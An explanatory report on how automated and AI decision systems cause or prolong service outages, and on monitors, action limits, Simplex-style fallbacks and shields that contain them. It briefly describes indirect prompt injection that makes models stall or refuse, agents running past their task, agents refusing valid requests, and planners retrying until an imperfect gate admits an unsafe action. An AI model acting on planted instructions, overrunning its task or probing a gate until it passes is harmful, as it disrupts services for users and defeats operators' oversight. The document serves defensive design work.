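# Availability risks from autonomous AI decisions, and the real-time monitoring and fallbacks that limit them

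## What availability means and how an automated decision can end it

Availability is the share of time that a service does what its users need, as quickly as they need it. Speed matters because, to most visitors, a page that takes two minutes to load is no better than one that never loads. Software now does much of the work of keeping services available. Programs restart servers, reroute network traffic, block suspicious users, drive cars and change the settings of live systems without anyone approving each step.

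An automated decision system is software that reads the state of something, chooses an action and carries it out without prior human approval. Examples include a fixed rule that adds servers when traffic rises and an AI agent, in which a language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text) chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Such a system can interrupt a service by failing or by making a wrong decision, and an attacker can cause either. How bad the interruption gets depends largely on how long the fault goes unnoticed and how much the system does in the meantime.

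### Availability as a number

Engineers usually compute availability from two averages:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF, the mean time between failures, is the average time from the start of normal operation to the next failure. MTTR, the mean time to repair, is the average time the service then stays down. *Understanding availability*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, defines availability as MTBF divided by the sum of MTBF and MTTR. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) uses the same ratio but calls the first quantity "mean time to failure". In AWS's example, a component that runs for 150 days between failures and takes an hour to repair is available 99.97% of the time.

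Operators state their availability targets in "nines". In Google's *Availability Table*, a 99.9% target allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year, a 99.99% target allows 52.6 minutes, and a 99.999% target allows 5.26 minutes.

The formula comes from hardware, and AWS's *Distributed system availability* cautions that distributed software (programs spread over many machines) fails for very different reasons. AWS's *Measuring availability* points out that the formula also treats a service as either up or down, whereas most failures affect only some users or functions. Google's *Embracing Risk* says that a time-based figure is usually not meaningful for Google, which recommends counting the share of operations that fail when a service can fail in part. The choice of measure matters for automated decisions. A fraud filter that wrongly turns away one customer in fifty never shows up as downtime, yet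 2% of legitimate operations have failed, twenty times what a 99.9% target allows.

Repair time consists of detection, diagnosis and action, and at 99.99% availability each part gets only minutes. Treynor and colleagues, all from Google, work through the example of a service with five critical dependencies, meaning other services whose malfunction makes it malfunction too. The dependencies use up 26 of the 53 minutes of downtime allowed per year. The remaining 27 must cover one full outage and three that each affect a fifth of the service. Together these equal 1.6 full outages, so each outage can last about 17 minutes. Two of those minutes go to detection, five to getting an engineer to start investigating, and ten to diagnosing the fault and mitigating it effectively. Published detection figures need careful reading because AWS counts everything up to the start of repair work as detection,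 while the actual detection delay ends earlier, at the first alarm that points to the fault.

Treynor and colleagues argue that a service should switch to a backup automatically, because by the time a person has stepped in, the allowed downtime has probably been used up. Their article also gives a reason for caution about automation. By their rule of thumb, a critical dependency needs one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it, so a 99.99% service needs dependencies with 99.999%. A decision system that every request must pass through is a critical dependency, so in such a service it can fail for only about five minutes a year, including time lost to wrong decisions.

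### Observe, decide, act

A decision system works in a loop. It observes a service through telemetry, the measurements, logs and alerts that people or programs use to judge the service's state. It decides using a fixed rule, a statistical model or a language model. Then it acts, and it observes the result in the next round. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this loop for AI agents, in which software prompts a model, processes the output, for instance by calling a function the model selected, and feeds the result into the next prompt.

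An error at one turn thus becomes an input to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain in which a tool returns an error, the agent reasons badly while trying to recover, and the run enters an endless loop. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures by where they surface: the reasoning, the control flow (stopping too early, failing to stop, repeating a step) or the action itself. Users see none of these stages, only the resulting interruption of service, which can take four forms.

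An automated system can make a service unavailable by stopping. If a taxi firm's dispatch program crashes, nobody gets a ride, even though the cars have fuel and the drivers are at the wheel.

An automated decision can make a service unavailable by arriving too late. If a shop's card terminal waits twenty seconds for the bank's fraud check and the check takes thirty, the sale fails even though the check correctly approves the payment.

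An automated decision can block legitimate use even when every machine involved is running normally, as when a bank's filter freezes the card of a customer who has gone on holiday. AI agents also decline valid requests, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts this among the six most common failure classes in production systems.

An automated decision system can also take an action that removes the service. For example, a cost-saving program might delete a server that has been idle for three weeks but is needed to run the monthly payroll. When a decision system stops, slows down or refuses, operators can often restore the service by bypassing it. A deletion is harder to repair because somebody has to rebuild the server, ideally from a last-known-good state, which is a stored copy of the most recent configuration that worked.

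One form of failure can lead to another. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), one practitioner reports agents that keep running after solving the task and call APIs (the interfaces through which programs use each other) until they hit rate limits. Any other program that shares the limit must then wait or go without. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) classes the same runaway use as a safety failure, along with failures that cascade across connected systems, though its severity ratings are the authors' judgement. Taxonomies and practitioners' comments are decent evidence that such failures occur, but they can't reliably show how often.

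### Accidents and attacks

The payroll server and overactive agent failures are accidental, but an attacker can cause the same failures on purpose. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers only deliberate attacks and leaves out design flaws that cause trouble without an adversary. They sort attacks by the attacker's goal. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system perform wrongly in a way that suits the attacker, and in a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information. For generative AI, they add misuse enablement, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used.

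An attacker can cause an availability breakdown by corrupting the training data or the model itself. A resource-exhaustion attack requires only the ability to send queries. The attacker submits an input that makes the model use far more time, computation or money than normal (NIST's nearest term is "energy-latency attack"). In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read later, and so doesn't need to query the system at all. Vassilev and colleagues describe proofs of concept in which the planted instructions give the model a time-consuming task before it answers, forbid it to use its search function, or lead it to return an empty reply. The user sees these as a late answer, a refusal and a stop, respectively.

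An action that removes a service is harder to classify under this scheme. If planted text leads an agent to shut down a company's database, this is an integrity violation in NIST's terms because the agent has worked towards the attacker's objective, but the database's users have also lost availability. Vassilev and colleagues allow for this overlap by listing some techniques under several goals. They also note that when software executes a model's output without human supervision, the damage can affect the availability of downstream applications. It helps to specify in each case whether the availability at risk is the model's or that of the service it controls.

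The goals also call for different remedies. A wrong answer leaves the service running and may go unnoticed for months. Nobody can undo a data leak. An outage is usually obvious to users and ends when the service returns, even if its consequences do not. Switching the system off stops further wrong answers and leaks, but it may cause an outage. Past records give some idea of how often a program fails by accident, but they are a less reliable guide to attacks, because an attacker picks the moment and can send the same input again after every repair.

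### Blocking, letting through, carrying on with less

Designers must decide in advance what a component does when it can no longer make decisions. On a fault, a fail-closed component blocks everything and a fail-open component lets everything through. Treynor and colleagues describe a bank vault that fails closed, denying every attempt to unlock it when its badge reader cannot reach the access database, and a building's exit door that fails open, letting people out unverified during a power failure. Which behaviour is safe depends on context, and one system can need both. For example, a system that loses its data source might fail open by serving stored data, then fail closed once the data are too old to be useful.

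Operators can also keep the service running in a reduced form, which engineers call graceful degradation. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* gives the example of Google Search, which under heavy load favours results from higher-ranked pages and may give up some accuracy. Gmail used to offer a simple mode that still let people open their mail but left out the elaborate styling and search autocompletion. Google's guidance on resilient design cites this mode, along with load shedding (returning errors to some requests so the server can handle the rest) and throttling (delaying responses so that clients slow down). Google's engineers advise choosing in advance what to give up, because an overloaded system without a plan will most likely fail at its weakest point, which may not be the safest place to fail. A fallback, the simpler way of running the service that takes over when operators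 lose or distrust the decision system, is often a reduced form of this kind.

Whether a system can stop safely depends on what happens while it is stopped. A payroll job can halt at midnight and resume at two. A train is usually safe standing still, but an aircraft in flight has no such safe state, and a patient who depends on a pacemaker cannot wait for it to restart. Treynor and colleagues advise that almost-perfect reliability is enough, but they name pacemakers and antilock brakes as exceptions.

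The effect of failing closed also depends on what the component guards. It tends to protect availability when the component guards risky actions. *Fail open fail closed*, an issue of the software newsletter The Coder Cafe, describes a service that must approve each reboot of a machine. When the service cannot reach the information it needs, it rejects the request, and the machines keep running. Failing closed tends to destroy availability when the component guards ordinary use, as in a login check, where the same behaviour would lock out every user.

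### How fast is real time?

Real-time monitoring is observation fast enough for an intervention to take effect before the harm passes a stated limit. "Real time" therefore has no fixed length in seconds. It depends on how fast the system acts:

changes made before intervention = action rate × (detection delay + response delay)

A hypothetical agent makes 10 changes a minute to a company's servers, and its changes start to go wrong. If an alarm sounds after three minutes and an engineer needs two more to halt the agent, it will have made 50 changes since the trouble began. Treynor and colleagues allow two minutes to detect a problem and five more to start investigating it. On those timings, the agent would make 70 changes before anyone looked at the problem, and twenty such agents running at once would make 1,400.

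The same formula gives the time available for detection and response. If the company can tolerate 20 bad changes, the two together must take no more than two minutes, which is feasible for a program but hard for a person on call. If a single change can end the service, as deleting the payroll server did, there is no time to respond, because the harm is done before anything can be detected.

At that point, only a limit set in advance can help. An action limit caps how many changes an automated system may make, or how much capacity it may affect, in a given time. A cap of 15 changes an hour would have held the agent to 15 in the first hour, however slow the engineer was. But a cap on the number of changes doesn't help when a single change is enough to make the service unavailable. In that case, the agent must not have permission to make the change, or something must check it before it takes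 effect. A runtime monitor can do this. It is a program that checks a decision system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs, and can block, replace or escalate them.

Winn Schwartau states much the same condition for security in general as P > D + R, meaning that protection must hold for longer than detection and response take together. In his example, a jewellery shop has no protection, so P is zero and the robbers have the full 121 seconds that the alarm takes to detect them and the police take to respond. An action limit adds protection time, as reinforced glass would in the shop.

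The calculation is rough because it assumes a steady rate, equal harm from every change and a stop command that works at once. Stopping at once requires a kill switch, a control that halts the system's actions without depending on the system itself. Some faults also go unnoticed for a long time. If nobody misses the payroll server until the end of the month, the detection delay lasts weeks.

Different kinds of evidence help show whether real monitors and fallbacks meet such limits, and they support different claims. Theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that a high enough action rate defeats any monitor that only reacts, but it cannot establish how common those conditions are. Incident reports document that a chain of events happened, often in great detail, though companies choose what to publish and seldom report an outage that a safeguard prevented. Controlled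 experiments can isolate a cause, usually on test systems simpler than a live service. Records and surveys of deployed systems come closest to showing how often events occur, but their figures depend on how each operator counts an outage. Laws and operating rules establish what operators must do, or have undertaken to do, but don't show that these measures work.

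## Theory of outages that automatic reactions cause or prolong

A retry is one of the simplest automated decisions. A program sends a request, gets no answer within a set time (the timeout) and sends the request again. This solves the problem if the network lost the first message, but if the server was slow because it had too much work, the retry adds to that work. Much of the theory of outages deals with reactions like this, which make sense for one component but can harm the whole service.

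### Metastable failure

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes a class of outages, called metastable failures, in which a service stays overloaded after the original cause is gone because its own reactions sustain the overload. This feedback is called the sustaining effect. A service in the stable state carries so little load that it recovers from a temporary overload by itself. In the vulnerable state it carries more, and although it may run well for months, a trigger such as a burst of traffic or a faulty update can push it into an overload from which it cannot recover by itself.

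Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it costs less. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the system can support 3,000 a second. When the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database and most of them time out. Requests that time out add no answers to the cache, so it stays nearly empty even after its servers have come back.

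Bronson and colleagues regard this feedback loop as the root cause, since many different triggers can start it. Brooker (2021), in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, agrees that fixing only the trigger leaves a service vulnerable to the next one. But he argues that their paper overstates its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

### Retries and wasted work

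Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Its clients, the programs sending the requests, wait three seconds for an answer and retry up to three times, so one request can produce four attempts. The server processes attempts in order of arrival and doesn't check whether the client is still waiting. Then background work on the server cuts its capacity to 600 requests a second. Huang and colleagues used the same capacities and load to introduce the subject in a conference talk.

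The queue now grows by 100 requests a second. After 18 seconds it holds 1,800, and a new arrival needs three seconds to reach the front. If the background work stops at 20 seconds, the server catches up and no client times out. If it lasts 30 seconds instead, clients start to time out and retry at 21 seconds, and arrivals climb from 700 a second to 1,400, then 2,100, then 2,800. When full capacity returns, more than 15,000 attempts are in the queue. The server needs over 15 seconds to reach the newest one, but the client that sent it times out after three.

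From then on the server completes 1,000 attempts a second, but none of them is useful. Brooker describes such a system as "Up, but down." Because every request fails, clients send each one four times. The queue therefore grows by 1,800 attempts a second, although demand is still the 700 requests a second that the service handled easily a minute earlier.

The overload in this example persists only because retries and wasted work each cause more of the other. If the server could discard abandoned attempts without using any capacity, it would answer 1,000 waiting clients a second while only 700 new ones arrived, so the number waiting would fall by 300 a second, however often they retried. If clients never retried, 700 attempts a second would arrive and the server would clear 1,000, so even a queue full of abandoned requests would shrink. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software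 Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) point to the general result that, in a standard queue without retries, a backlog empties in time proportional to its length whenever demand is below capacity.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, using a simulated server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30. After a large enough surge, the server uses its capacity on retries of requests it has already served, and the backlog grows without limit. According to their analysis, clients can prevent this by waiting longer before each successive retry, but they prefer to have the server put new requests ahead of retries. In their worked example, the server could then answer all 700 new requests in time and use its remaining capacity of 300 on the backlog. Brooker warns that many systems have no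 clear order of priority, though telling a first attempt from a retry is presumably easier than ranking customers.

Without such a change, operators have to cut demand. As long as every request fails, each new request brings four attempts, and the queue drains only if fewer than 1,000 attempts arrive per second. New demand must therefore fall below 250 a second. At 300, clients would still send 1,200 attempts. The operators have to turn away almost two thirds of their usual traffic, on a server that could handle all of it in normal operation. Huang and colleagues prove a general version:

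safe load = normal capacity / (largest growth in load × largest loss of capacity)

Both terms in the denominator are multipliers. Here the load can grow fourfold and the reactions don't reduce capacity beyond the wasted work, so the safe load is 1,000 / (4 × 1) = 250 requests a second. A service whose normal load stays below this figure never suffers a metastable failure. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. To serve 700 requests a second safely with three retries, the operator would need capacity for more than 2,800. *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) calls avoiding the vulnerable state "a moot solution", partly because some systems cannot avoid it.

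The formula gives a load that is safe in the worst case, but a smaller cut in demand is sometimes enough. Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and receives 9.5, with three retries and a nine-second timeout. The queue was still full 600 seconds after a 200-second surge to 20 requests a second. The formula would put the safe load at 2.5 requests a second, yet cutting arrivals to 8 brought a quick recovery. This was probably because the queue held only about 100 requests, so the wait was about ten seconds, close enough to the nine-second timeout that some clients still got answers.

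A short queue can prevent the failure. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) ran the same surge against a simulated server with two queue limits. The server handled 10 requests a second, and clients waited up to five seconds for a response. The server recovered when the queue had room for 35 requests, but never when it had room for 150. These results fit the wait times, which are 3.5 seconds for a full queue of 35 and 15 seconds for a full queue of 150.

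### Evidence from incidents and test systems

Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports to see whether metastable failures happen in practice, and they describe 22 at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days. In more than half of the cases, engineers had to reduce load directly to recover. One database cluster that normally ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity recovered by itself once the trigger had gone, as the formula predicts.

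The reports often lacked detail, and Huang and colleagues say they used their best judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. They also searched specifically for this pattern, among incidents serious enough to publish. The study is good evidence that metastable failures recur at very different companies, but it can't show what share of all outages they make up. The AWS figure comes closest to measuring that share, but it covers only one company.

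The same researchers reproduced the failure on a small database cluster that received about 6,200 requests a second, with a three-second timeout and up to four retries. They cut the main server's processing power for a few seconds at a time. The cluster recovered from a 78% cut lasting ten seconds, but after an 80% cut lasting ten seconds, useful output stayed about 90% below normal. It recovered from an 80% cut when the cut lasted nine seconds, or when it lasted ten seconds but the load was about 30% lower. Four experiments can't locate the tipping point exactly, but they show that a small difference in a disruption can determine whether the system recovers. A person who needs five minutes to start investigating would be far too late to prevent such an outage. *RetryGuard* (2025), a proposed defence against retry storms, uses a faster signal. According to its analysis, the retry rate climbs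 very steeply as original demand passes capacity, so a simple count over a short period can detect the change.

The mathematical models leave a lot out. Alvaro and colleagues replace individual timers and retry counts with average rates. Isaacs and colleagues, who use the same kind of model, say these approximations get worse as retries multiply, which is when operators most need them. Their simulations also ignore competition for the processor and the behaviour of the program that spreads requests over servers. When they ran a test service on real cloud infrastructure, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation, and they hadn't yet found out why.

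Some of these failures don't look like overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. The retry models also assume a fixed reaction, such as three retries. An AI agent might respond to the same overload differently each time, so the formula's "largest growth in load" has no known value unless an action limit sets one. The calculations also treat triggers as accidents, but an attacker could sustain an overload just long enough to make the service fail.

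### Removing machines that look unhealthy

Many services check their machines automatically and stop sending work to any that fail the check. Take ten identical machines, each at 70% load. Together they do the work of seven machines, and the others inherit whatever a removed machine was doing:

load on each remaining machine = (number at start × load at start) / number remaining

If the health check removes three machines in error, the remaining seven run at 100% of capacity. If it removes one more, the load on the remaining six rises to 117%, so they fall behind and respond slowly. Most health checks treat a slow machine as faulty, so the next removal raises the load to 140% and the one after that to 175%. By then the check is reacting to overload that it caused, and each removal makes the remaining machines more likely to fail the check.

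A cap on removals stops this loop. Better measurements would not, because the overloaded machines really are too slow. Suppose the operator wants no machine above 90% load, since queues get long well before 100%. Eight machines would run at 87.5% and seven at 100%, so the cap is two removals. The cap has to change with the load. The service could lose four machines at 50% load, but none at 85%.

When the check is right, the cap causes some requests to fail. If four of the ten machines are broken, a cap of two leaves two broken machines in service, and the quarter of requests sent to them fail. The six good machines answer the rest, running at 87.5% of capacity. Without the cap, all the traffic would go to those six, loading them to 117% of capacity, and before long nearly every user would get a late answer or none. The calculation assumes identical machines, evenly spread requests and no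 retries. With retries, the failed requests would add load, and the cap would have to be tighter.

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a cascade of server failures at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A storage server was short of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that distributes data. The program kept sending data to the server, which kept crashing and rebooting. Eventually a failure detector classified the server as beyond repair and took it out of service. This reduced the total space available, so more servers ran short, crashed and were removed, ending in what the paper calls a catastrophic failure.

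### Gray failure

Health checks can also pass a system that is failing. Huang, Guo and colleagues say that a system has a gray failure when at least one of its users finds it unhealthy while its own monitor reports it as healthy. In one Azure case, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had lost most of their network connection, possibly because of a driver bug. The monitor received their regular "still alive" signals through a local channel that didn't use the network, so it reported no problem. Nobody repaired the machines until a customer complained.

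Spare equipment can make gray failures worse. When a network switch stops dead, traffic takes another route. When a switch silently loses some of its traffic, it stays in use. Huang and colleagues consider a request that a server must split among m other servers, with n switches at the core of the network. The chance that the request passes through one particular switch is

1 − ((n − 1) / n)^m

With four switches and 20 servers, this comes to 99.7%. So one bad switch can delay nearly every request, and a network with more switches is more likely to contain a bad one. The authors, who worked on Azure, say from experience that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they publish no count.

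An operator can tighten the health check to catch gray failures, but a stricter check also marks more machines as failed when they are only busy. This makes the cap on removals more necessary.

### Why copies of one model err together

In the removal example, the risk of an outage depends heavily on whether the mistakes happen independently. Suppose each of the ten machines has its own AI model to judge its health, and each model wrongly removes a good machine in 1% of checks. If the errors are independent, four or more machines are removed at once in about two checks per million. Now suppose all ten models are copies of one model and read the same shared measurements. An input that misleads one copy misleads all ten, so the whole service goes down in one check out of a hundred. The average number of wrong removals is the same in both cases (one for every ten checks), so an accuracy test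 that counts errors would not reveal the difference.

Besides their inputs, copies of a model share training data and the gaps in what they learned from it, and an operator who installs a bad update usually installs it everywhere. Language models choose their words partly at random, so ten copies won't always give the same answer, but the randomness doesn't fill a gap that all of them share. A majority vote among copies therefore adds little protection, and neither does a backup that runs the same model, because the same flaw can make them all fail (a common-cause failure). Real deployments lie somewhere between full independence and perfect agreement, and the calculation can't show where.

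### Hochstein's conjecture

Retries and health checks are meant to make services more reliable, but they can also contribute to outages. Lorin Hochstein, who blogs about software and incidents, proposes a general version of this in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017). Once a system is reliable enough, he suggests, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual step meant to contain a minor incident or unexpected behaviour by a subsystem whose main purpose was to improve reliability. His examples are three AWS outages. The 2012 outage involved a memory leak in a program that monitored the health of storage servers. In 2015, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service. The 2017 outage involved a manual intervention to find out why a billing system was running slowly.

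This pattern is likely because engineers deal with ordinary faults first, and the outages that remain tend to be unusual. Brooker adds that retries lower the error rate engineers check every week but make rare outages worse, so a team guided by its weekly figures will keep adding retries. Hochstein has since extended this concern to AI agents that repair live systems, in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026).

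Three chosen examples don't test the conjecture, though. The retry-driven failures that Huang, Magnusson and colleagues found seem to support it, but the researchers had searched for outages that sustain themselves. The word "involve" is also very loose, because retries and health checks are everywhere in large systems and almost any major outage will involve one. A fair test would be to take every major outage at several operators, including later ones such as AWS's in October 2025, and check whether each would have happened or lasted as long without the reliability feature.

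Even if the conjecture is true, services could have more outages with less automation. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, write that resilience mechanisms prevent or mitigate "the vast majority of failures" in the public cloud. The claim is plausible, though they give no figures and are judging their own employer's systems. Incident reports don't cover the outages that automation prevents. For example, a service might have 1,000 faults a year, each of which would cause an outage if nothing reacted. If automation handles 995, misses five and causes ten outages of its own, the incident log shows 15 outages, two thirds of them due to automation. The conjecture then holds, but the service would have had 1,000 outages without the automation.

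Counting outages can also make automation look better than it is, because availability depends on how long outages last. If each of the 995 faults would have caused three minutes of downtime, automation has prevented about 50 hours of it. But if each of the ten outages automation caused lasts eight hours, which is within the most common range in Huang, Magnusson and colleagues' study, it has added 80 hours, and the service would have been more available without it.

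## Theory of monitors and fallbacks

If automation prevents more outages than it causes, switching it off would lead to more outages. Engineers can instead let a capable but unproven system make the decisions and keep a simpler one ready to take over. Control engineers have worked out when this is provably safe, but their proofs rely on a good model of the system being controlled, and software services often don't have one. Monitors also reduce availability somewhat, and a backup helps much less than it seems to if it can fail for the same reason as the original.

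### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. Its original purpose was to let engineers upgrade control software safely while a plant was running. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program.

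Suppose one program sorts lists quickly but is too complex to prove correct, while a slower one is simple enough to prove. The fast program runs first and can reorder items but can't add, change or delete any. A verified checker then checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program doesn't finish before a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correctly sorted list, even if the fast program is full of bugs. The wait is never longer than the timer, the check and the slow sort take together.

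It is often impossible to tell whether a command to a physical machine is correct, so Simplex checks whether the simple controller could recover from its effects. When the complex controller proposes a command, a decision module predicts the states that the command could lead to. If the simple controller could recover from those states, the command goes through, even if it looks unusual. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

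*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable set contains the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the machine within the recoverable set. Some admissible states are not recoverable because machines have inertia. Foo's slide summary of Sha's 2001 article, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, points out that a driver can't prevent a crash by braking just before the car hits the wall.

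Take a driverless shuttle whose simple controller can only brake, losing 5 metres per second of speed every second. If the brakes respond at once, the shuttle can still stop in time when

distance to obstacle ≥ speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 10 metres per second, the shuttle needs 10 metres to stop. The decision module must switch before the obstacle is that close, because it checks only ten times a second and the complex controller might accelerate between checks, by up to 2 metres per second every second. At maximum acceleration, the shuttle would cover 1.01 metres before the next check and reach 10.2 metres per second, from which it needs 10.4 metres to stop. So the module must switch if the obstacle is closer than about 11.4 metres. In general, the complex controller may act only if every state it could reach before the next check is still recoverable.

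Switching back needs a stricter condition. If the complex controller regained control as soon as the distance passed 11.4 metres, it could head for the obstacle again, and the two controllers might swap several times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore uses a dwell time, a period in which the simple controller stays in charge so the machine can settle before the complex one returns. A long dwell time lowers availability because the service keeps running in its reduced form after the danger has passed.

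Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its flight control software has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states in which the secondary one could keep it stable. The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex software do not corrupt the simple controller or the switch, and if the simple controller runs on time and works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

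These conditions are easy to break. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how a fault in the operating system can crash the simple controller or the decision module, leaving the machine unprotected. Timing is another weak point. Adhikary and Dey (2026) write in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't consider a real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

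### Runtime assurance and shielding

Simplex belongs to a wider family of methods called runtime assurance, in which a trusted program watches an untrusted controller and overrides it when necessary. These methods suit learned controllers such as neural networks, which nobody can fully verify before they go into service. Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a single predefined manoeuvre as its fallback, a roll and a pull (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Designers can focus on verifying that manoeuvre and the rule that triggers it, rather than whatever was flying the aircraft.

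Some later designs don't require a backup that engineers have verified in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) presents one that relies on checks during operation instead. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes variants that check whole sequences of commands as the system runs and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

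Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a model of the environment, computes the risk of every action in every state, and blocks the actions that are too risky. In one test, an agent had to cross a small simulated world without slipping into lava. An unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training, while shielded agents broke it only a few times.

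A shield removes some of the controller's options but leaves it in charge, so it may disrupt a service less than a full switch to a fallback. But *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) points out that shields commonly pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback controller, without accounting for how well the system can perform afterwards. Long-term guarantees also require a complete model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) notes that an existing method without such a model typically looks only one or a few steps ahead.

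An operator who replaces a learned controller every few months would like a guarantee that doesn't depend on the controller at all. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a gate between the controller and the machine can provide one. Testing proposals one at a time isn't enough. Suppose the gate wrongly admits each unsafe proposal with a probability of 5%, and the controller keeps proposing until something gets through. If every proposal is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it admits one within k attempts is

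1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This comes to 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. Language-model planners normally retry after a refusal, so the problem can arise without an attacker.

The remedy is for the gate to compute the full set of permitted actions without relying on the controller's claims. If this set has at most a 1% chance of containing an unsafe action at a given step, retrying at that step cannot raise that chance. The proof also requires a certified fallback and a controller that can act only through the gate. Wan and colleagues warn against waiving the check when the controller reports high confidence, since a bad controller could always report high confidence. Simplex is the special case with one proposal per step and a fully known state.

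### Why AI agents are harder to cover

The shuttle's guarantee relied on sensors that measured its state, an equation that predicted what each command would do, and brakes that worked from any recoverable state. An AI agent that administers a company's servers has no close equivalent. The effect of deleting a server depends on who was using it, and no equation predicts that effect.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that an agent's possible failures are open-ended, so nobody can list them at design time. It proposes guarantees that are bounds on probability rather than proofs. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt older safety methods to language-driven controllers as an open question. Designers can still borrow the separation of roles from those methods. In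 *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of industrial advice from language models, the model proposes an action and an independent program decides whether it is eligible. This setup lacks the formal guarantees of a verified system.

Poor visibility sets a limit that no gate can get around. Suppose that an abandoned server and the one that runs the monthly payroll look alike in the telemetry. Wan and colleagues prove that, for any gate,

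chance of allowing the harmful deletion + chance of blocking the harmless one + distinguishability ≥ 1

Distinguishability is 0 if the telemetry is the same for the payroll server and the abandoned server, and 1 if the gate can always use it to tell them apart. If it is 0, a gate that allows the payroll server's deletion at most 1% of the time must also block at least 99% of attempts to delete the abandoned server. Better telemetry would help, as would an action that is acceptable in both cases, such as copying the whole server before deleting it.

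Many of an agent's actions also cannot be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 software tools that agents can use. They judged that 203 of them change something, and classed 115 of those as irreversible, a category that includes disclosing information and permanently destroying data. The labels are rough, because they were drafted with AI assistance, and when one author reviewed a sample of 148, also with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft. The reviewer rated most of the others as harder to undo than in the draft.

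Some parts of a service do have a usable model, though. The earlier cap on removing machines needs only simple arithmetic and works like the shuttle's braking distance. It would hold even if an AI agent were removing the machines, but it would not protect against the agent deleting the database.

### What false alarms cost

A monitor that looks for rare events has to be extremely accurate. Take a service that makes 1,000,000 automated decisions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its monitor detects 99% of the harmful decisions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it catches 9.9 harmful decisions and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so about 1,000 of its 1,010 alarms are false. If each alarm puts the service into fallback for 30 seconds, the false ones alone account for about 8.3 hours a day. (If alarms come at random moments, some of these periods overlap, and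 the total is nearer seven hours.)

The effect of spending 8.3 hours a day in fallback depends on how well the fallback works. If it serves every user slightly less well, the harm may be small. If it fails 5% of requests, it loses as many requests each day as a 25-minute complete outage, while a 99.9% availability target allows less than a minute and a half. The operator could instead block only the suspicious decisions and leave everything else running, but that would still turn away 1,000 legitimate requests in a million, which is as many failures as a 99.9% target allows.

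Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more harmful decisions through. Suppose the false alarm rate falls to 0.01% and detection falls to 90%. False alarms now cause 50 minutes of fallback a day instead of 500, but the monitor misses one harmful decision a day instead of one every ten days. With a fallback that fails 5% of requests, the change avoids the equivalent of 22.5 minutes of complete outage a day and lets through 0.9 more harmful decisions a day. It is worthwhile only if a harmful decision does less damage than 25 minutes of complete outage, which is probably true of a wrongly approved card payment but is not true of a deleted customer database.

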